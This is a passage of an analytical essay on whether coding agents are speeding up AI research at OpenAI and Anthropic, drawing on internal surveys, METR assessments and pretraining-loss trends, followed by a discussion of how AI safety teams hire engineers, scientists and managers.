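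This looks like the gain in throughput that Bricken expected from faster engineering. But OpenAI's supply of compute grew significantly over the same period, and more chips would have allowed more experiments even without agents. The count also gives pointless experiments the same weight as informative ones. OpenAI described compute as a limit that may become more important as other limits ease.

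In August 2026 OpenAI restricted experiments with its Astra model for security reasons, which provided some accidental evidence that chips were scarce. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning, training in which a model improves by trial and reward, fell by 59.2 per cent. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the free chips, making up about 85 per cent of the drop, so they evidently had other runs waiting. It is less clear how valuable those runs were, since a lab that has already paid for its chips has reason to keep them busy with almost anything.

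The agents were still uneven. OpenAI followed up in November with *Research acceleration*: The jagged frontier, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main figures:

| Work given to agents | Estimated success without human help |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% in March, 35% in October |
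| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25%, August to October |

The weak spot, code for running models, is close to Douglas's main work at Google. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise since March may not be due only to better agents. The September report had also found that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote. That fits with people still deciding the direction of the research, although an important decision can take very few words.

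The November report also included a hypothetical question relevant to the old argument between compute and labour. The median researcher would have given up 30 per cent of their team's compute, or 40 per cent of its headcount, to keep frontier coding agents. If progress falls no faster than compute, losing 30 per cent of its compute should slow a team by at most 30 per cent, so these researchers valued the agents at no more than a 1.4-fold speed-up for the team. With the elasticity of 0.70 implied by Douglas's guess, the figure is about 1.3.

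That is far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The two surveys cover different companies, and OpenAI's researchers may have imagined falling back on older agents instead of none. But the answers needn't conflict. People can each produce several times as much while their team moves only somewhat faster, if the team spends much of its time waiting for experiments. Researchers would also give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their chips, which fits this explanation.

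METR tried to compare human labour, agents and experiments by measuring all three in dollars. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that a further 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then let agents try to improve a record from March 2026 and worked out each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human would achieve as much as the agent by spending the same amount. Below that budget, the agent achieves more than a human for the same money.

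The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. At METR's price for human work, $3,000 buys an improvement of a little over 1 per cent. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were only random variation in training times, and they disappeared when METR ran the code again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real but modest improvements.

A test by Anthropic seems to give the opposite result. Anthropic has each new model speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to get a fourfold speed-up. The results probably differ because of the starting code. Anthropic warned that its multiples depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, while contestants had already broken the NanoGPT record dozens of times. Agents seem very good at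 finding easy gains and much worse at finding more after experts have already improved the code.

In METR's small test, AI agents did the labour and nearly all the money went on compute, with experiments making up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR thought its set-up was wasteful, because the agents had constant access to a large group of chips and probably ran more experiments than they needed. On the other hand, training a NanoGPT model takes under two minutes, and a research team testing large models would pay far more for each experiment. The study also compared agents with unaided people, so it can't show what a person working with an agent would achieve.

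### Has research itself sped up?

Code, experiments and completed tasks are all inputs to research. Finding out whether AI models are improving faster requires looking at the models themselves, and the cause of any speedup is hard to work out.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

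Agents are one possible cause. On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued for a more ordinary one, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once and used the compute it had in reserve. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. The loss curve can't separate these explanations, since both predict a sudden drop. It also doesn't show what kind of research helped. In small experiments covering 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that better data had made pretraining 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it only 3.7 times as efficient.

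Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to solve science problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Two broader measures of capability show no matching break for OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

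METR had better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the pace on an index combining many benchmarks was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4.

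METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Other rival explanations remain possible.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed another explanation, that Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and agents were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. METR accepted that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but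 thought that AI was behind most of the current pace. Anthropic's later progress should help to decide between the two explanations, because a one-off change in training would leave it on a faster but steady trend, while help from AI should keep raising the pace as the agents improve.

If METR is roughly right, the result is also evidence about how far extra labour can substitute for compute. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing. Redwood Research disputed this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guessed that making research labour about five times faster would be enough. A doubling by October fits Redwood's guess better, unless the gain from agents had grown enormously since the spring.

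METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. That would count against the low ceilings in the economic models, and against Douglas's expectation that compute would hold back a lab with plenty of programmers. But outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

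## What this means for engineers and scientists in safety teams

Much of the safety research at AI companies follows the loop Douglas described. A safety team that can afford one more hire needs to know which step is slowing it down, and people who want to join need to know which steps to get good at. Job titles give only a rough idea of which steps these are.

### How far the titles differ

By April 2024 Anthropic was advertising for a *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* (alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend). Applicants needed significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, some experience of empirical AI research and some familiarity with technical safety work. They didn't need formal qualifications. It was a bonus to have written research papers or worked with large shared code bases and Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines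 that share out computing jobs).

Anthropic later widened the job title to *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, covering both jobs with one vacancy, and in late 2025 it still listed exactly the same bonuses. Anthropic wants someone who could call themselves "both a scientist and an engineer", but describes the duties of "a Research Engineer". Another joint vacancy, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning*, is for someone to lead the development and implementation of ways to train models to be more honest and better at moral reasoning.

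Pay doesn't separate the titles either, because each joint vacancy has a single range. In early 2026 Anthropic offered $350,000 to $500,000 in San Francisco and £250,000 to £270,000 in London. The 2024 job, which had only "engineer" in its title, paid $280,000 to $600,000, so it wasn't a junior role.

The division between research and production is clearer. MATS Research, which runs a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that some safety staff at the leading AI companies test new ideas, while others build the successful ones into the company's products. The second group has to make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions, which requires years of software experience. Labs mostly fill these production jobs with engineers they already employ, so an outsider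 is more likely to get a research job, whatever its title.

Alec Radford reportedly divided the work in the same way, with someone else writing the production code. But even if the story Douglas heard is accurate, Radford wrote his own experimental code, so his example doesn't show that a scientist can do without programming.

### The case for engineers

Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) that a shortage of engineers was limiting the company's safety work, and that several other safety organisations thought the same was true of theirs. OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before, and it did surprisingly well at a wide range of tasks. This gave safety researchers a real system to experiment on, and experiments on large models need a lot of software.

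Jones also said that the big safety labs wanted to interview anyone who could write a substantial pull request (a proposed change to shared code) for a major machine learning library. Six days later, in a recruiting email titled *[Job] AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*, Jones wrote that such pull requests were "what all our research reduces to". Jones was making this argument as a recruiter, and *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* ends by asking readers to send any great engineers they know to Anthropic.

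The career stories that Bricken and Douglas told Patel in 2024 seem to support Jones. Bricken thought it helped that he rarely got blocked. If something broke in another part of the code base, he fixed it, or at least patched it well enough to get a result. He had seen other people stop there and ask for help.

Douglas said he was good at picking important problems that nobody had solved well, often because one team couldn't move until another did its part. He would take on the whole problem, learn what he needed from Google's specialists and keep arguing for the solution until people accepted it. Because he knew both chips and algorithms, he could tell his pretraining colleagues which designs would run well and chip designers which algorithms to expect in three years.

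Douglas said that when people lack the usual background, labs look for initiative and one piece of world-class work. Andy Jones used few resources to write a paper on scaling laws in board games, and as Douglas understood it, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to hire Jones almost at once. Simon Boehm, on Anthropic's performance team, wrote what Douglas considered the reference guide to making a basic calculation run fast on a graphics chip. Chris Olah, who leads Bricken's team, had no formal background in machine learning when he sent Jeff Dean a cold email. Dean told Douglas that Olah was one of the most important hires he had ever made.

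The technical evidence comes mainly from interpretability. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can often understand. In *4 Lessons from Anthropic on Scaling Interpretability*, Strad summarises a discussion in which Anthropic's researchers described moving this tool from small models to commercial ones. The mathematics stayed fairly simple, but the autoencoder no longer fitted on one chip, so the team had to split it across many. The training data also had to be shuffled, which slowed the experiments more and more as the data grew towards petabytes (millions of gigabytes). Eventually the team stopped to build a new shuffling method.

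*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives figures for a similar job. Goodfire wanted to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, which required recording the model's internal activity on 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, this would take almost a year. Goodfire's engineers instead modified software that companies use to serve models to customers, so that it copied out the activity without delaying the model. One machine with eight chips then handled 14,000 tokens a second, and ten such machines could finish in about six hours. A simpler method on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

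The engineers cut the wait for that step to less than a twentieth of what it had been. Some of the gain came from skipping the features that speed up generating text, because they realised they needed the model only to read existing text. A research engineer who didn't understand the experiment could easily have spent weeks on those features.

### Weighing the success stories

Douglas's and Bricken's careers are weaker evidence than the shuffling problem, because Patel interviewed two people who had done very well and nobody knows how many equally quick and stubborn engineers failed. Both men attributed some of their success to luck. Bricken happened to join a group of people chatting at a conference and met Tristan Hume, who was then working on interpretability at Anthropic. He thought he would otherwise have waited at least another year to apply.

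Douglas had failed to get into the graduate programmes he wanted and was working at McKinsey while doing his own research from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. most nights. James Bradbury, then at Google, noticed his technical questions online. Google hired him as an experiment in pairing a very keen newcomer with some of its best engineers, who taught him intensively for two or three months. Douglas also became friendly with senior people, which helped him win arguments. The experiment worked again with a colleague who had never been to university, but two successes aren't enough to estimate how often it would work.

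Douglas also thought that thousands, probably tens of thousands, of engineers at Google were about as good at software as he was, and that plenty might do much better on a well-defined task. If so, coding ability can't explain why he had more impact than they did. He had better teachers and more persistence, and he chose better problems, which is a form of research taste. Coding ability still mattered for getting hired, since both men had to pass the standard interviews. Bricken also mentioned candidates who seemed great until it turned out they couldn't code.

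### What employers asked for

A survey of employers avoids some of these problems. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Carson Jones and colleagues conducted 31 interviews for MATS with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. They sorted researchers into three types. Connectors link theory to experiments and start new research agendas. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next experiment. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects.

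| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety teams at large labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organisations with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

This mostly supports Andy Jones's view. Small organisations preferred Iterators to machine learning engineers, and large labs most wanted Iterators who could plan a series of experiments on their own. Both wanted the mix of skills that Anthropic's joint job title describes. The labs also set a very high bar for software skill, because their large code bases can overwhelm newcomers.

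Few employers wanted Connectors. One interviewee said a new ideas person's ideas "would have to be really good", since many such people don't have good ones. But a commenter pointed out that asking employers about Connectors is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it would like. Most small safety organisations grew up around one founder's idea and need people to carry it out. The study measured existing organisations' vacancies, which are different from what the field lacks.

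A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the study's ranking for large labs because they thought it undervalued research engineers, without whom the team's 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet would have been "completely, 100% impossible". But the commenter also quoted an April 2024 hiring notice in which the team called managers the most important role it was trying to fill. Bricken had told Patel only weeks earlier how badly the team needed engineers.

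The two shortages are easy to reconcile because engineers and managers are complements, so a team that keeps hiring engineers soon runs short of managers. Olah, Carter and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Circuits Updates* that the team had hired 10 people in 2023 and now had 17, in a field with perhaps 50 full-time jobs worldwide. One of the MATS authors estimated that each new manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. About 18 months after the study, Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest remaining gain in building up the field was finding more Amplifiers.

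In its late 2025 interviews, MATS Research found a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can mentor only a few people well. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from people who have worked with the candidate. MATS Research called research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Even a three-month project often didn't show whether someone could work independently or did well only under close supervision.

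Empirical researchers can reply that people acquire taste by running experiments. yams and colleagues describe Iterators who begin by working on whatever they have heard is useful, and become more discerning as they run more experiments and talk to others in the field. They contribute along the way, whereas an aspiring Connector may produce little for a long time. One of them added that each research agenda could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. I find this convincing as an account of where future mentors will come from, but less so as an answer to the present shortage, because training them takes up current mentors' time.

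### Tractable work and hard problems

Hiring people who run experiments faster helps only if the experiments are worth running. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most people in the field work on problems because they are easy, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagined two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge them. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Everyone can see that he is making progress on something, but it is very hard to measure whether his work makes advanced AI any safer. As this happens again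 and again, the field fills up with people like Bob. Wentworth also thought that researchers flinch from problems where they can't see a first step, then find reasons to work on something easier.

If Wentworth is right, better engineering gives Bob more results but doesn't help Alice. Surveys of hiring needs, like the MATS ones, would also be skewed, because the organisations that survive to answer them are the ones that produce visible results. Wentworth wanted the field to recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc.

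Douglas had also recommended working backwards from the problem and going where others hadn't. The problems he described at Google were neglected because no team would take responsibility for them, and a determined engineer can fix that. Hardly anyone knows how to start on Wentworth's problems, however, so it is much less clear that determination helps.

One LessWrong user who later reviewed Wentworth's post replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensibly prioritising tractable problems. The reviewer also said that most work in many fields is poor, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. Another reviewer liked Wentworth's account of flinching but thought that people with well-developed taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem.

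In his post, Wentworth mostly assumes that the field is looking in the wrong place, and he accepted that under his model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. He explains how a field could go wrong without noticing, but he doesn't show that it has. The tractability reply is also incomplete, because a problem that people can solve is worth solving only if the answer matters. A high score on a small experiment may not carry over to production models, as Anthropic found with its agents' safety project, so somebody still has to judge whether the score measures the right thing.

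### Hiring as agents took over the coding

Evidence on how hiring has changed is thin, and much of it is about what employers expect. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS Research in late 2025 that their way of working had already "completely changed" in three years. Teams were moving towards agents that build entire features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones because they could spot and correct badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted the generated code as it was, and it later had to be rewritten. These are impressions from interviews, but they make sense, because an agent saves little time if nobody can tell whether its work is any good.

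Job advertisements have changed less than the work. In June 2026, when Claude was already writing most of the company's code, Anthropic was still advertising the joint alignment role, for someone to "build and run elegant and thorough machine learning experiments". The job board showed 400 open roles at the company. The listing offered $350,000, the bottom of the range from March, though one listing is too little to show a trend. The company clearly still wanted people for this work, but an advertisement doesn't show how many it hired, how senior they were or what the interviews tested, and companies often reuse old wording.

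The larger changes are predictions. Organisations that spoke to MATS Research expected that within two to five years they would need fewer people for junior technical work and more with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. In the comments, MATS Research added that labs still want Iterators, but prefer those with exceptional taste because they expect AI to replace much of an Iterator's work.

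MATS Research said it hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up. The 2024 interviewees also disagreed about future needs. I trust these employers more on whom they want now than on whom they will want in 2028, especially since agents may get better at research judgement too.

Advice to applicants has to change because agents can now write pull requests, which makes Andy Jones's test much less useful. An employer probably learns more by watching a candidate find the flaw in a pull request. MATS Research suggested giving trainees practice in large shared code bases and having mentors write structured assessments of each trainee's taste, speed, communication and independence. Some employers wanted longer trial periods to see who could work alone, while others wanted four-week trials so they could screen four or five times as many people.

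None of this solves the problem facing people early in their careers. Iterators have developed taste by running many experiments, often as junior members of a team. If agents run those experiments and employers hire fewer juniors, fewer people will learn to become the senior researchers the field already lacks.
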